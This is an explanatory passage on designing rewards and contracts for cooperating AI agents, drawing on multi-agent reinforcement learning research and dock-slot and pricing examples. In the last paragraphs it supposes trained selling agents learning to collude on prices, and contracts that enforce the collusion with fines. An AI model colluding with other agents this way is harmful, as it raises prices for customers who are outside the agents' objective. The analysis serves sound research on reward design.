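Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the choice of contracts is wide enough and everyone can observe the state of the game, every equilibrium in which agents make only credible threats gives the highest possible total reward. But the proposer gets all the gain. B would earn 1 per round without the contract, so A can ask for a signing fee worth up to 2 per round. At the maximum fee, A gets 5 per round and B gets 1. Limiting the payments makes the result fairer but may lower the total. If several agents can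 propose contracts, the highest total is no longer guaranteed.

The experiments covered contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games. In one game, an ambulance lost 100 points for every step it was delayed, while cars lost only 1. The cars had no reason of their own to give way, but a contract let the ambulance give them points for doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total at all three group sizes, while agents trained separately did not. Agents that could only give one another voluntary gifts also fell short of it, because gifts without a prior commitment don't change which outcomes are equilibria.

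In Cleanup and Harvest, standard training often settled on poor contracts. The researchers therefore first trained agents to play under randomly chosen contracts, then trained them to propose and accept contracts. This two-stage training did at least as well as a single controller for all the agents in every case except Harvest with two agents, where the agents had enough space to avoid competing for apples.

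Christoffersen and colleagues designed the possible contracts by hand, and their simulations enforced the payments automatically. At a real dock, somebody would have to work out who took whose slot and collect the fine. The problem of wrong attribution then returns when several agents contribute to a delay.

### Which interests to count, and how to measure them

To include B's deliveries in A's score, the overseer has to know or estimate them. Tennant and colleagues note that their norm is easier to apply than the sum because it requires only the opponent's last move. Hughes and colleagues add that privacy may prevent anyone from seeing the group's total reward. A rough estimate can be enough. With w = 1/2, A keeps whenever the overseer believes that taking costs B more than two deliveries, so underestimating the true cost of three doesn't change A's choice as long as the estimate stays above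 two. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) tries to avoid the estimate by using an agent that sees only its own reward and models its opponent's strategy.

If the overseer asks B's company how many deliveries B loses when it loses a slot, the company has a reason to exaggerate. If the true number is 0.5 but the company says 3, training A on the sum teaches it to give up one delivery to save B half of one. If the overseer instead infers B's interests from its behaviour, as with the shared value prior, B can still act in ways that misrepresent them. Trades provide a better check. If A offers B the slot in exchange for one delivery, B gains by accepting only if the slot is worth more than one delivery to B.

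Some losses to B are also a normal part of competition. Suppose A and B can both bid for a client worth ten deliveries, and preparing a bid means making one fewer delivery. If A is scored on the sum of both agents' deliveries, its score includes the ten whoever wins, so A learns not to bid and lets B have the client. The client then gets one offer instead of two. An overseer could avoid this by penalising only harm caused by unacceptable means, such as taking a reserved slot, and ignoring losses B suffers because A made a better offer.

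A smaller weight also preserves some competition. In the vending-machine example, suppose both sellers charge $2.00 and A cuts its price by one cent. A's profit rises from $50 to $99, and B's falls from $50 to zero. A will refrain from the cut only if w is at least 0.98, and smaller price cuts push that threshold closer to 1. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how large a share of the total payoff each player would have to receive, on top of its own payoff, for the best joint outcome to be an equilibrium. The share is one half in the dock example, but no finite share is enough for this kind of price competition.

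With the full sum, however, A learns to collude, because the sellers make $100 a day between them if they both charge $2.00 and only $50 if they both charge $1.50. Subtracting what customers pay would not fix this. The score would then be −$100 at either price, because 100 customers buy a drink in both cases and a higher price only moves money from them to the sellers. The overseer would have to give the customers' money more weight than the sellers', or penalise price fixing directly.

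A contract could make the collusion more stable. If A and B agree that whoever undercuts the other pays a fine of $50, neither gains by cutting its price. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because the total being maximised includes only the agents in the game, not the customers.
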